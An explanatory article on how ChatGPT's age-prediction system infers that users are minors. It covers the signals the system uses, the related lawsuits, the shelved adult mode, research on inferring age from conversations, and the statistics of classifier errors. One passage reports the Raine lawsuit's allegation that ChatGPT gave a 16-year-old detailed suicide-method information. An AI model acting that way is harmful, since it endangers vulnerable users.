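# How ChatGPT's age-prediction model infers that a user is a minor

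## What age prediction is and why OpenAI built it

Age prediction is OpenAI's name for software that estimates whether the person using a ChatGPT account is under 18. It runs on ChatGPT's consumer plans and uses information OpenAI already has, including facts about the account, such as how long it has existed, and patterns in how someone uses it. If the software estimates that the user is probably a minor, ChatGPT automatically turns on content limits and other safeguards called teen protections.

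An account keeps working when it moves from the adult version of ChatGPT to the teenage one. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the user gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. If an adult passes the check, OpenAI restores the adult version and stops running predictions on that account. The estimate can change over time, so someone who has used the adult version for months may later be moved to the teenage one.

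### Why a birth date is not enough

OpenAI asks people how old they are, but a birth date typed into a form is easy to falsify, and minors have the most reason to do it. A 15-year-old who wants the adult version only has to pick an earlier year, while an adult gains very little by pretending to be 15. A user's claim to be 15 is therefore fairly good evidence of their age, and much better evidence than a claim to be 25.

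OpenAI's rules fit this asymmetry. Under the arrangement in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 goes straight into the teenage version. Someone who gives an adult birth date can still end up there, because OpenAI treats age prediction as an extra check on top of the date. (The stated age is also one of the things the model takes into account.)

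Age assurance is the general term for establishing a user's age by any means. It has four main kinds, and ChatGPT uses at least three of them, probably all four. In self-declaration, the user gives a birth date. In age prediction, the service infers an age from the user's behaviour, which requires no new information from the user but produces an estimate that may be wrong. In facial age estimation, software estimates an age from an image of a face without identifying the person. In a document check, the service takes the date of birth from a government ID.

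For what OpenAI calls age verification, an outside company called Persona checks a live selfie, an ID or both. The requirements depend on the country, and in Italy Persona may ask for both. When it has both, it also compares the selfie with the photo on the ID to check that the ID belongs to the person holding it. OpenAI says it never receives the images, only a date of birth or an age prediction. A selfie on its own therefore presumably goes through facial age estimation, though OpenAI doesn't use that term.

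Stronger evidence of age generally requires users to give up more privacy. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), announced the plan in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, he called asking adults for ID a privacy compromise worth making. Most people avoid that compromise because OpenAI runs age prediction across consumer accounts, and ordinarily only adults who want to dispute the result need to provide a selfie or ID. Prediction also reduces privacy, because OpenAI has to analyse how people use the product.

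### The two errors

A system that sorts people into "under 18" and "18 or older" can go wrong in two ways.

| | ChatGPT treats the user as an adult | ChatGPT treats the user as under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| **The user is under 18** | Missed minor (a false negative): no teen protections | Correct: teen protections apply |
| **The user is 18 or older** | Correct: the adult version | Misflagged adult (a false positive): teen protections apply until the adult corrects the mistake |

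An adult wrongly flagged as a minor gets a notice, runs into restrictions and has a reason to complain. But a minor wrongly classified as an adult sees the ordinary adult version and may be happy with it, so OpenAI can't rely on that user to report the mistake.

OpenAI said from the start, in *Building towards age prediction* (2025), that it would use the under-18 experience whenever it was not confident of someone's age or had incomplete information. With any given model, this default means missing fewer minors but misclassifying more adults as minors. Reducing both errors requires a more accurate model or better information about the user.

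### From a lawsuit to a separate teenage version

On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in a California court over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had died by suicide that April. They allege in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) that ChatGPT began as Adam's homework helper, became his closest confidant, and then gave him detailed information about methods of suicide. Most of the complaint concerns the behaviour of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. But the Raines also argue that a reasonable company would have included age verification and parental controls, and they asked the court to order parental controls and mandatory age verification for ChatGPT users.

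By their account, Adam's early conversations covered geometry, chemistry homework and California's rules for teenage drivers. Topics like these can suggest a user's age, which is why one might try to infer it from what the user does. Nobody can say whether a model would have classified Adam correctly.

On 16 September 2025, three weeks after the suit, OpenAI published its plan in two posts. In one, Altman set out three principles: privacy for conversations with AI, freedom for users within broad limits, and protection for teenagers. He acknowledged that these conflict and said that for teenagers, safety comes before privacy and freedom. OpenAI can apply that rule only if it knows which users are teenagers, and it gave this as its reason for building an age-prediction system. In the other post, OpenAI called the system a long-term project and warned that even the most advanced systems would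 sometimes struggle to predict age.

Neither post mentions the Raines, so the link between the lawsuit and the plan rests on timing and content. The parents asked for age verification and parental controls, and OpenAI then announced its own version of each. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025) places the two events in a single sequence, as part of a two-month stretch in which OpenAI had been "vacillating on user safety". It seems very likely that the suit at least sped up the plan. OpenAI chose to build something considerably weaker than what the Raines had asked for. Mandatory verification would require everyone to prove their age, while age prediction spares most adults that step but will miss some minors.

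Before age prediction was ready, OpenAI planned to offer parental controls, which it previewed in a post on 29 September. Vaishnavi J, who runs a youth safety consultancy, counts the post as OpenAI's third on teenagers in two weeks (*Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, 2025). Parents would be able to link their account to their teenager's, turn off features such as memory, set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and receive a notification if the system detected acute distress. OpenAI described these controls as the most reliable tool for families in the meantime. However, an automatic system could also cover teenagers whose parents never set up the controls.

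OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on 20 January 2026. The company said in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) that running the model on real accounts would help it learn which signals improve accuracy, so it expected to keep adjusting the model after launch. The European Union rollout was to follow "in the coming weeks" because of regional requirements. The help page now has specific instructions for Italy, so the verification process operates in at least part of the EU. In Bloomberg's report on the launch, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, Panzer (2026) noted that OpenAI had faced seven lawsuits over psychological harm in 2025.

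On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which combines the protections with study tools, homework reminders and additional controls for parents. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, described it as going to every under-18 that OpenAI "can detect", so a teenager who gives a false birth date gets it only if the age-prediction model identifies them as a minor. An adult whom the model mistakes for a minor now also gets a product designed around schoolwork.

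The legal pressure on OpenAI has continued. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states announced separate but coordinated suits against the company. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of the accusations resemble those Meta settled that August.

### Adult mode

OpenAI's two stated aims are to protect teenagers and to give adults more freedom. A company that can't tell adults from children has to choose one set of rules for both. In September 2025, Altman gave two examples of things an adult should be able to get and a teenager should not: flirtatious conversation and help with a fictional story that depicts a suicide. The company's internal phrase for this approach to adults was "Treat our adult users like adults".

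In October 2025 Altman took the idea much further and announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults starting that December, a plan that became known as adult mode. Built In's *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content* reports that he credited the systems that separate minors from adults with making it possible to "safely relax" some restrictions. When critics objected, he compared the policy to R-rated films. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes a post by the investor Mark Cuban, who wrote, "I don’t see how OpenAI can age gate successfully enough."

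Cuban had a point, because adult mode would make both kinds of error more harmful. Without adult mode, a minor mistaken for an adult loses the teen protections, but ChatGPT still restricts erotic content for everyone. Once adult mode is available, the same mistake could give a 14-year-old access to sexually explicit conversation. An adult mistaken for a minor would also lose more, because they would be shut out of the feature that age prediction was supposed to make possible. Teenagers would have a new reason to pass as adults, so more of them might try to deceive the model.

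In December 2025 Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, moved the expected launch of ChatGPT's erotic mode to the first quarter of 2026 and said the company would strengthen age prediction first, as Storyboard18 reported, citing The Verge. The following month OpenAI briefed its wellbeing advisory board, whose members unanimously opposed the plan. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, they warned that erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependency and that minors would find ways around the protections. The planned feature was limited to text, with erotic images, voice and video still excluded, but age prediction had at times reportedly misclassified about 12 percent of minors as adults.

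OpenAI postponed the launch of adult mode again in early March 2026. Its spokesperson said in a statement published by Android Authority (2026) that the company wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely and wanted long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a decision.

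Age-classification errors were one of several reasons OpenAI shelved erotic ChatGPT, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Even a perfect age classifier would not have resolved the others. Models trained on sexual material produced illegal scenarios that engineers found hard to filter out. Some employees doubted that the feature fitted the company's mission, and some investors saw little money in it.

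Adult mode remains on hold. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that it had no launch date and that ChatGPT's existing limits still applied to requests for erotic content. No news of a launch had appeared by early December. OpenAI began using age prediction while adult mode was still only a plan, and expanded its role in August, five months after shelving that plan. For now, the system mostly serves the first of OpenAI's aims, and adults get the more modest freedoms of ordinary ChatGPT.

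## The signals the model uses

OpenAI has named five signals its age-prediction model can use: the age a user gives, how long the account has existed, the times of day when someone uses it, patterns of use over time, and the general topics of the conversations. It hasn't published how it measures any of them, or whether using ChatGPT at midnight, for example, makes someone look younger or older.

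The names come from two documents with slightly different wording.

| Signal | Announcement, January 2026 | Help page, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated age | "a user's stated age" | Not among the examples |
| Account age | "how long an account has existed" | "how long your account has existed" |
| Times of day | "typical times of day when someone is active" | "the times of day you use ChatGPT" |
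| Usage patterns | "usage patterns over time" | "how and when your account is used" |
| Topics | Not among the examples | "general topics you talk about" |

OpenAI's January and November lists don't show whether the model used topics from the start or OpenAI added them later, because neither list is complete. OpenAI introduced the January list with the word "including", and the November list gives examples of what the system "may" look at. Topics were in the public wording by 7 October at the latest, when the Chinese technology site IT之家 covered an update to the help page in *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式* (2026). But *Your Data Has an Age*, a newsletter about the January launch, had already included "the topics you explore" among the signals.

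The model may also still use stated age. It is missing from the November examples, but OpenAI hasn't said it dropped the signal, and elsewhere on the help page it still mentions "the age associated with your account" as something ChatGPT may use.

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) lists age estimation in a group of purposes for which the company may use account details, whatever users type or upload, logs, usage data, device information, cookies and information from outside sources. The same group includes keeping billing records and answering police requests, so it is unclear from the policy which of these data the age model uses. The policy does allow OpenAI to estimate age from the content of conversations as well as their timing.

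### Stated age

The model can override an adult birth date, but the date is still evidence of age, since most people who give one are presumably telling the truth. Minors who lie may well choose a birth year that makes them 19 rather than 54. If so, a stated age of 19 deserves more suspicion. OpenAI hasn't said whether the model draws this distinction. If it does, people who really are 19 would be more likely to be mistaken for minors, because their true birth date would look like a common lie and they resemble 17-year-olds in most other respects.

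An adult who mistypes their birth year and so gives their age as 15 has, as far as OpenAI knows, declared themselves a minor. The Age setting in ChatGPT shows the account's age category but doesn't let the user edit the birth date.

### Account age

Account age has the clearest logic of the five signals. ChatGPT opened to the public on 30 November 2022, so the oldest accounts are now four years old, and OpenAI's minimum age for users is 13. Anyone who met that minimum when they opened an account in the first week is at least 17 today and will be an adult by the end of 2027. A 14-year-old who signed up at 13 has an account less than two years old.

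Inferring a user's age from the age of their account only works if people followed the rules. A ten-year-old who signed up in December 2022 with a false birth date would now have a four-year-old account and be 14. A parent might also pass an old account on to a child.

A new account is much weaker evidence, because adults of every age open new accounts too. New accounts also have almost no history, so the model has little data for the other signals. A reader made this point in a comment under Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s*, and asked how many prompts the model would need to reach a reliable conclusion. OpenAI hasn't given a number, but its policy is to use the teenage version when information is incomplete.

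An old account may therefore help both as evidence in itself and as a place where other evidence builds up. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) offers some indirect support. Language models in that study inferred the characteristics of social media users much better from real survey participants' accounts than from accounts the researchers had made up. The researchers suggested that older accounts with a natural history contain richer clues. Age was the hardest characteristic to infer correctly from the made-up accounts.

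### Times of day

Teenagers, unlike most adults, usually spend the middle of a weekday at school. OpenAI records when people use ChatGPT and what time zone they are in, so it could check whether someone's activity fits a school timetable.

The best recent evidence for such a timetable comes from data on phone use. *Beyond Screen Time* (Schmitt, Gieseler and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.6 million app events from 1,972 people: 243 Danish teenagers aged 13 to 17, 262 Germans aged 14 to 25, and 1,467 people from around the world. The Danish teenagers' phone use followed the school schedule, while the other groups showed weaker patterns within the day.

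That makes time of day a plausible signal, but the researchers didn't try to predict anyone's age from it. Their data also differ from records of ChatGPT use, because all three groups used an app that helps people cut down on phone use, and it mostly recorded when they opened the apps they had chosen to limit. The groups differed in country and recruitment as well as age, so age may not explain the whole difference. The Danish data come from September to December, when school is mostly in session, and time of day would presumably be a weaker signal during the summer holidays.

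Many adults also follow the school timetable. Teachers keep almost the same hours as their pupils, and many parents arrange their working day around the school run. By contrast, a nurse on night shifts may use ChatGPT at 3 a.m. and sleep when office workers are most active. Whether the model would classify her as a teenager depends on how teenagers in OpenAI's data use ChatGPT at that hour, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed. Minors without a normal school day, such as those who are taught at home or have left school to work, could look older than they are.

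### Usage patterns over time

"Usage patterns over time" is the vaguest of the five signals. It could mean how often someone opens ChatGPT, how long they stay, which features they use, or whether their activity drops when the school holidays start. The help page's phrase, "how and when your account is used", is no more specific. In October, IT之家 described the signal as how, and how often, the account is used. Frequency would be natural to measure, but the English wording in November doesn't include it.

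Some of these patterns could well differ by age. A school pupil might use ChatGPT heavily in the weeks before exams and hardly at all in August, while an accountant's use would follow the tax year. But university students and professional tutors also work around exams and long holidays, and an adult taking evening classes could show much the same pattern as a teenager with homework.

Shared family accounts are harder to classify, because the model estimates one age for an account that two or more people use. If a mother uses ChatGPT for work in the morning and her 14-year-old son uses it for homework in the evening, either classification is wrong for one of them. OpenAI lets adults verify their age, but once the mother does so, the predictions stop and her son has the adult version for as long as they share the account.

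### General topics

The topics a user discusses are probably the most informative signal and certainly the most intrusive. A question about a ninth-grade chemistry worksheet suggests a school pupil, while one about remortgaging a house suggests an adult. OpenAI's phrase "general topics" suggests broad categories rather than individual remarks, but the company hasn't explained how it assigns them. Some software has to process the conversations to identify their topics.

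The worksheet may not belong to the person typing. A parent may paste it in to help a daughter who is stuck, or a teacher may have written it. Adults also often use ChatGPT for their own schoolwork. *What ChatGPT Users Want* summarises research by OpenAI and a Harvard economist that covered 1.58 million messages from logged-in users over 18. Tutoring and teaching accounted for about a tenth of the messages. Among users who gave their age, those between 18 and 25, only a few years above the line the model has to draw, sent around 46 percent of the messages. Some of these users were presumably minors with false birth dates.

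Users can also choose their topics to try to influence the model's prediction. In *ChatGPT will now predict your age*, a forum thread about OpenAI's plans, people joked about mentioning haemorrhoids, grandchildren and an eighteenth wedding anniversary to pass as older, but nobody in the thread tested whether this would work.

### How well conversations reveal age

Researchers were inferring age from writing long before chatbots. Early studies in this field, called author profiling, used word choice and style to estimate the age and gender of people who wrote blogs and social media posts. Language models have made this easier because they can use indirect clues without special training for the task. Two studies from 2026 come closest to what OpenAI is doing, and their findings differ somewhat.

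The more encouraging study, *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a language model could tell from a conversation alone that the speaker was under 18. The 1,665 test conversations were in Chinese and split evenly between minors and adults, and none directly stated the speaker's age or school stage. To make the adults harder to tell apart from minors, the researchers included young adults with worries similar to a teenager's and adults studying for university or professional exams.

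With a simple prompt, Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model identified about 88 percent of the minors. It also wrongly flagged roughly 149 of the 832 adults, or 18 percent (calculated from the published precision and recall). The researchers then used the same model in a stricter procedure. The model had to link each clue to the person speaking, so a remark about someone else's homework or a memory of school didn't count. Weak clues such as emotional tone or family conflict counted only if several agreed and nothing stronger contradicted them. The procedure also gave the model up to three similar conversations for comparison, along with information about timing and context. With these changes, it identified 90 percent of the minors and wrongly flagged about 52 adults, or 6 percent.

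Most of the improvement came from misclassifying fewer adults as minors. This suggests that a careful system can often distinguish a student doing homework from a parent or teacher helping with it. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its model makes this distinction, but it can't if it uses only a broad label such as "school subjects".

The numbers don't carry over to ChatGPT. A language model wrote the test conversations from anonymised requests for help and the contents of textbooks and exam syllabuses, so the clues to a speaker's age are probably clearer than in real conversations. Half the speakers were minors, and the true share on ChatGPT is unknown. OpenAI can also use months of history and facts about the account, which this system didn't have. Zhang and colleagues present their results as evidence about a controlled test rather than about real platforms.

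People don't find the task easy either. Fifty adults judged a set of 40 conversations, chosen to include many difficult ones, and got 72.6 percent right on average. On the conversations the researchers had marked as borderline, their accuracy fell to 54.8 percent, barely better than chance.

The other study used real ChatGPT histories, and its results were much worse. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete histories of 1,057 adults in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, with their consent. They removed every message that their filter flagged as an explicit statement about the user's identity, then asked an open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B, to place each person in one of four age brackets (18–24, 25–34, 35–44, and 45 or over).

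The language model scored 0.51 at predicting age bracket on weighted F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Always guessing the most common bracket would have scored 0.23. A much simpler statistical model reached 0.48, so the language model added little. It scored 0.76 for gender and 0.86 for country. When it settled on the right age bracket, it typically needed 70 percent of the person's history to do so, compared with 5 percent for gender or country.

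The model tended to underestimate the ages of people with contemporary interests. It put older users who discussed 3D modelling software, for example, into younger brackets. It correctly classified none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. Going by the published figures, it placed roughly 180 of the 668 people aged 25 or over in the 18–24 bracket. If OpenAI's model has a similar bias, the adults it misclassifies as teenagers will include some middle-aged people with youthful hobbies as well as people who recently turned 18.

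Zaman and Garimella's study included no minors, so it didn't measure how well anyone can tell a 16-year-old from a 20-year-old. Sorting people into four age brackets is also a different task from deciding whether someone is under 18, and being in school is more obvious from a conversation than being 30 rather than 40. Zaman and Garimella deliberately removed the most useful messages to find out what remains after a company anonymises its data, which OpenAI has no need to do. The study also used Llama 3.3, which is two years old. A newer model, or one that OpenAI trained on its own accounts, might do considerably better.

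Before filtering removed them, messages containing personal information made up about a third of the total. Only 1.5 percent of these gave the user's age, but 25 percent concerned work or education, which can also indicate how old someone is.

Conversations also seem to be a better source for age than older kinds of online data. Zaman and Garimella had search and video histories as well for 212 of the Indian participants. The model scored 0.54 for age on ChatGPT conversations, 0.49 on YouTube searches, 0.44 on Google searches and 0.39 on YouTube viewing. The ads someone sees also contain some information about age. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) reports that a Gemini model guessed people's age bracket from the ads they had been shown and was right 41 percent of the time, about twice the rate of always guessing the most common bracket. On average it was less than one bracket off, but even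 an error that small can put a user on the wrong side of a strict cutoff at 18.

### Slang, typing style and late nights

Press and newsletter accounts of age prediction often claim more than OpenAI has said. *Your Data Has an Age* told readers that the system looks at "how and when" they say things, and gave late-night activity as an example. OpenAI's phrase, "how and when your account is used", covers timing but doesn't obviously extend to writing style. OpenAI has never singled out late nights, and it hasn't named slang, spelling, emoji or any other feature of how people write.

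The model may still use some of these style cues. Author profiling research shows that writing style contains information about age, and OpenAI's lists of signals are open-ended. But relying on style would be risky, because adults also use slang and a teenager who writes carefully would look older. Zhang and colleagues classed communication style among the weak clues that should never decide a case alone. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that the model uses style, so an adult placed in the teenage version has no good reason to assume that their writing was the cause.

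### The privacy objection

To find the minors among its users, OpenAI has to analyse the adults as well. Many people dislike that idea even if they accept the purpose. After receiving an email from OpenAI about the change, the person who started the forum thread agreed that protecting children was a good idea but was "heavily against" being analysed for it. This is only one user's complaint, but there is a serious version of it.

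People don't choose what a company can infer from what they type into ChatGPT. Someone might discuss a geometry problem and a row with their mother without intending to provide evidence of their age. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes how disclosures that seem harmless separately can reveal unexpected things in combination. Zaman and Garimella cite legal scholars who argue that European data protection law gives people rights over the data a company collects about them but very little protection against what it infers. Timing data can also be revealing. Schmitt and colleagues matched unlabelled records of app activity to the right person 15 to 22 percent of the time, although those records showed which apps people opened as well as when.

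OpenAI replies that it puts teen safety ahead of privacy when the two conflict. This position has considerable merit, since asking everyone for ID would intrude more on most adults' privacy. ChatGPT also has to process a conversation to answer it, so age prediction adds a new conclusion drawn from data OpenAI already holds.

But the reply defends age prediction in general, while the strongest objection is to analysing the topics users discuss. Topics can reveal a lot about a person's life, whereas account age and the times of day someone is active reveal fairly little. Analysing topics would be hard to justify if the model were nearly as accurate without them, but adults also have something to gain if it prevents a large share of the mistakes. After months of running the system, OpenAI may already know how much topics improve accuracy, but it hasn't published the result.

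Zhang and colleagues took a narrower approach, in which the system made an estimate only when a request concerned the speaker's age, stage of schooling or risk as a possible minor. They considered it unnecessary profiling to estimate the age of everyone who mentions school. In a separate test, the system started an estimate in about 86 percent of the cases that called for one. OpenAI runs predictions across consumer accounts, which avoids missing cases in this way but includes users whose requests give no reason to estimate their age. Zhang and colleagues also argued that nobody should use such an estimate alone to trigger high-stakes automatic actions, and that uncertain cases need human review and a way to appeal.

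Users can email OpenAI's privacy team to object to how the company uses their data for age prediction. They can also end the predictions by verifying their age through Persona, though this requires sharing other personal information.

Not everyone can use verification to stop the predictions. A 16-year-old can't prove that they are 18, so a teenager who doesn't want OpenAI to analyse their conversations to predict their age can only send the email. Many adults may also be unable to verify, because the help page offers verification as a way to stop predictions only if the option is available in the user's settings, and OpenAI hides that option from accounts it has already identified as adult. Some of these adults may still be able to verify, since the page elsewhere tells adults that they can do so "at any time" and suggests opening the verification page in a browser to see whether an account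 is eligible. The setting that keeps conversations out of model training is separate, and OpenAI doesn't claim that it turns age prediction off.

The email route has more force in Europe, where people have a legal right to object when a company justifies using their data by citing its "legitimate interests". OpenAI relies on legitimate interests for age estimation only where the law doesn't require the processing, so this right will cover less as more governments require companies to check ages. Even where the right applies, the company can refuse an objection if it shows compelling grounds for continuing, and OpenAI would presumably argue that protecting children is one.

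## How signals become an estimate of age

OpenAI hasn't published what type of model it uses for age prediction, which features the model takes in, how much weight each feature carries, or what data the company trained it on. (A feature is a signal turned into a number, such as the share of a user's messages that arrive between 3 and 6 p.m. on weekdays.)

The general method is publicly known. A classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, would combine several weak signals into a single number, the estimated probability that the user is under 18. ChatGPT would then compare that number with a threshold to decide which version the user gets.

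### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented except the base rate, which is the share of users who really are minors. Press reports say that about 100 million of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users are under 18. That makes one minor for every eight adults, so before the classifier looks at any signals, the odds that a user is a minor are 1 to 8. (Even the 100 million must be an estimate, since minors who give a false age don't show up in a simple count.)

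Each signal then multiplies the odds that the user is a minor by the signal's likelihood ratio, which is how common the signal is among minors divided by how common it is among adults. If 40 percent of minors and 20 percent of adults have new accounts, the ratio is 2, and learning that an account is new doubles the odds. A ratio below 1 lowers the odds.

Suppose someone with a new account is mostly active after school, asks about school subjects and has given an age over 18.

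| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of being a minor | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | – | 0.125 (1 to 8) | 11.1% |
| New account | 2 | 0.25 | 20% |
| After-school activity | 3 | 0.75 | 42.9% |
| School topics | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Stated age over 18 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 37.5% |

The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, which here is 0.6 divided by 1.6, or 37.5 percent. This user is more than three times as likely to be a minor as the average user, but is still probably an adult.

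The stated age lowers the estimate from 75 percent to 37.5 percent, but the result depends heavily on how often minors lie. If nearly all adults give an adult age, a ratio of 0.2 means that about one minor in five does too. If half of minors did, the ratio would be 0.5 and the final estimate would be 60 percent. Meta (2022), describing the classifier it uses to tell teenagers from adults on its platforms, called false ages a common problem across the industry but gave no figure.

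The base rate matters just as much. Half the speakers in Zhang and colleagues' test conversations were minors. Starting from even odds, the same four signals would give an 83 percent probability that the speaker is a minor. Educated Guesswork's *Understanding age assurance accuracy*, a blog post on the statistics of age checks, gives the example of a COVID test that is wrong 5 percent of the time for both infected and uninfected people. If one person in ten is infected, someone who tests positive has a 68 percent chance of having COVID, not 95 percent.

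### When signals overlap

Multiplying the ratios gives the right answer only if the signals are independent within each group. Among adults, for example, being active after school would have to be unrelated to asking about school subjects. But the adults who use ChatGPT heavily at four in the afternoon probably include many teachers, tutors and parents helping with homework, so multiplying the ratios for hours and topics counts some of the same evidence twice.

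Suppose that 80 percent of minors and 20 percent of adults ask about school subjects, which gives the ratio of 4 in the table. Among people who are active after school, the share is still 80 percent for minors but rises to 40 percent for adults, so the ratio is only 2. The final odds fall from 0.6 to 0.3, and the probability that the user is a minor falls from 37.5 percent to 23 percent. In the extreme case, where the hours add no information beyond the topics, the ratio of 3 is left out of the calculation and the probability is 17 percent.

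Statisticians call the simple multiplication method naive Bayes, "naive" because it assumes the signals are independent. Other methods handle overlapping signals better. Logistic regression fits all the weights together, so it divides the weight between signals that carry the same information. Decision trees and neural networks can also let the meaning of one signal depend on another. A chemistry worksheet might then count heavily toward a prediction that the user is a minor for most accounts, but hardly at all for one whose owner also writes lesson plans.

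Overlap doesn't always mean that the evidence is weaker than it looks. Zhang and colleagues point out that some clues become informative only in combination. They also tested their system without the similar conversations it normally used for comparison and without the added information about timing and situation. It found slightly more of the minors, 92 percent instead of 90, but wrongly flagged about 118 of the 832 adults instead of 52 (calculated from the published precision and recall). Because they removed all of this context at once, it's unclear how much of the difference came from timing.

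A company can make the same mistake when it combines entire age checks. Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper (2026) warn in *Age Assurance Online* against multiplying the rates at which different checks wrongly reject people. For example, someone who covers their face for religious reasons may be unable to use either a selfie check or an ID check that compares faces.

A classifier's output may look like a probability without being an accurate one. If the estimates are well calibrated, about three in eight of the accounts that score 37.5 percent belong to minors. OpenAI can test calibration only on accounts whose owners' ages it knows.

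### The problem of training labels

A classifier gets its weights from examples, in this case accounts paired with their owners' ages. Errors in these ages, called labels, can carry over into the model. OpenAI could get these labels from the ages users state or the ages they verify, but it hasn't disclosed whether it uses one, both or something else.

Stated ages are plentiful but sometimes false, and the false ones are mostly adult ages. If one minor in five claims to be an adult, as in the example, then about one in 41 users who give an adult age is a minor. These few users are the ones OpenAI most needs to find, but if a model were trained on stated ages, its training data would label them all as adults.

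A model that learned from honest teenagers might still identify many minors who lie about their age, provided they use ChatGPT in much the same way. If OpenAI then scored the model against stated ages, it would count these correct predictions as mistakes. But minors who lie about their age may well behave differently. They might do less homework on ChatGPT and more of whatever they wanted the adult version for, and the model would then tend to miss them.

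Stated ages probably don't fully explain how OpenAI trained the model, because the company has named stated age as one of the model's signals. A model trained to predict stated age would just copy it if it were also an input. Presumably OpenAI either has another source of training labels or adds stated age in a separate step, after estimating age from the other signals.

Verified ages are more reliable, particularly when they come from an ID. A selfie gives a rougher answer, since Educated Guesswork puts the average error of typical facial age estimation at one to two years. The bigger problem is that the people who verify are a self-selected group. Many will be adults whom the model mistook for minors and who cared enough to correct it. Few will be minors, who usually have nothing to gain by proving their age. (There is one exception. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user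 turns 18*, a teenager who is about to lose the teen protections too early can verify their age to keep them.)

Training on verified accounts alone could therefore teach the model to treat signs of youth as signs of adulthood. For example, the verified accounts that ask homework questions at four in the afternoon might belong almost entirely to adults. OpenAI could avoid much of this problem by training on stated ages and using verified ages as a check, with some correction for which users verify. It could also recruit a panel of teenagers and adults and verify everyone's age, but that would be slower and more expensive.

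To test its classifier, Meta removed identifying details from posts that gave strong clues to age, such as birthday posts, then had staff read them and mark each author as a teenager or an adult. Meta said it could take years to collect enough of these labels in a new language. AI may since have made this kind of work easier. Meta's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* reports that AI models now help review complaints about underage accounts, and that this was faster and more accurate than human review alone in the company's tests.

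OpenAI could also get labels from ChatGPT users who mention their age in conversation, but these users may not resemble those who don't. In Zhang and colleagues' data, every training conversation explicitly revealed the speaker's stage of life, and none of the test conversations did. An older kind of language model trained on the first group found only 64 percent of the minors in the second, while Gemini, prompted without that training, found 88 percent. Gemini is also far more capable, so the labels probably explain at most part of the gap.

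### Repeated prediction

OpenAI keeps updating its estimates, so an adult account could move into the teenage version even if the user's habits never change. When the person in the example signs up, the classifier has only two signals, a new account and a stated age over 18. The odds that the user is a minor are 0.05, a probability of about 5 percent. A few weeks of homework questions after school raise that probability to 37.5 percent. If the threshold lies between those two figures, the account moves.

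An estimate could also change because the user starts an evening class, the account is no longer new, or OpenAI has changed the model. Meta reruns its classifier regularly to include the latest information and retrains it from time to time. OpenAI hasn't said how often it reruns or retrains its model.

Rescorla and colleagues consider behavioural signals better suited to being a backup than the primary age check, mainly because they require a history of the user's behaviour. Everyone therefore starts with a default level of access, which will be wrong for some people. The researchers also warn that relying on past behaviour may discourage companies from deleting records of it, though too little is public to tell whether this is happening.

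Running the model repeatedly gives it more chances to catch a minor and more chances to misclassify an adult. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that each monthly run has a 1 percent chance of flagging a particular adult. If the runs were independent, about 11 percent of such adults would be flagged at least once within a year. In practice the figure would be well below that, because repeated runs would mostly flag the same people. Educated Guesswork distinguishes random errors from deterministic ones, which tend to recur when the same person retakes the same test. A teacher whose account looks like a pupil's in October, for example, will probably look the same in November.

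OpenAI can also move an account from the teenage version to the adult one. When it identifies the account's owner as 18 or older, it gives about a week's notice before removing the protections and also notifies any linked parent. It is gradually introducing these automatic moves. OpenAI describes no waiting period for an adult account that moves into the teenage version, where the protections apply immediately. This difference makes sense if OpenAI considers it worse to remove protections from a minor than to restrict an adult temporarily.

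Verification stops the predictions, so a verified teacher can fill ChatGPT with ninth-grade worksheets without being moved again.

### What OpenAI can learn from running the model

OpenAI said in January that running the model helps the company learn which signals improve accuracy. The usual way to test a signal is to train one version of the model with it and one without, then compare their results on accounts whose owners' ages are known. OpenAI hasn't described its own tests or published the results.

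Deployment supplies new labels, but mostly for adults whom the model mistook for minors. Suppose the model moves 1,000 accounts into the teenage version, 600 belonging to minors and 400 to adults, and half of those adults verify their age. OpenAI then learns of 200 mistakes. The remaining 800 accounts include another 200 adults who couldn't or chose not to verify, and OpenAI can't distinguish them from the minors using verification records alone. A minor whom the model has left in the adult version has no reason to verify.

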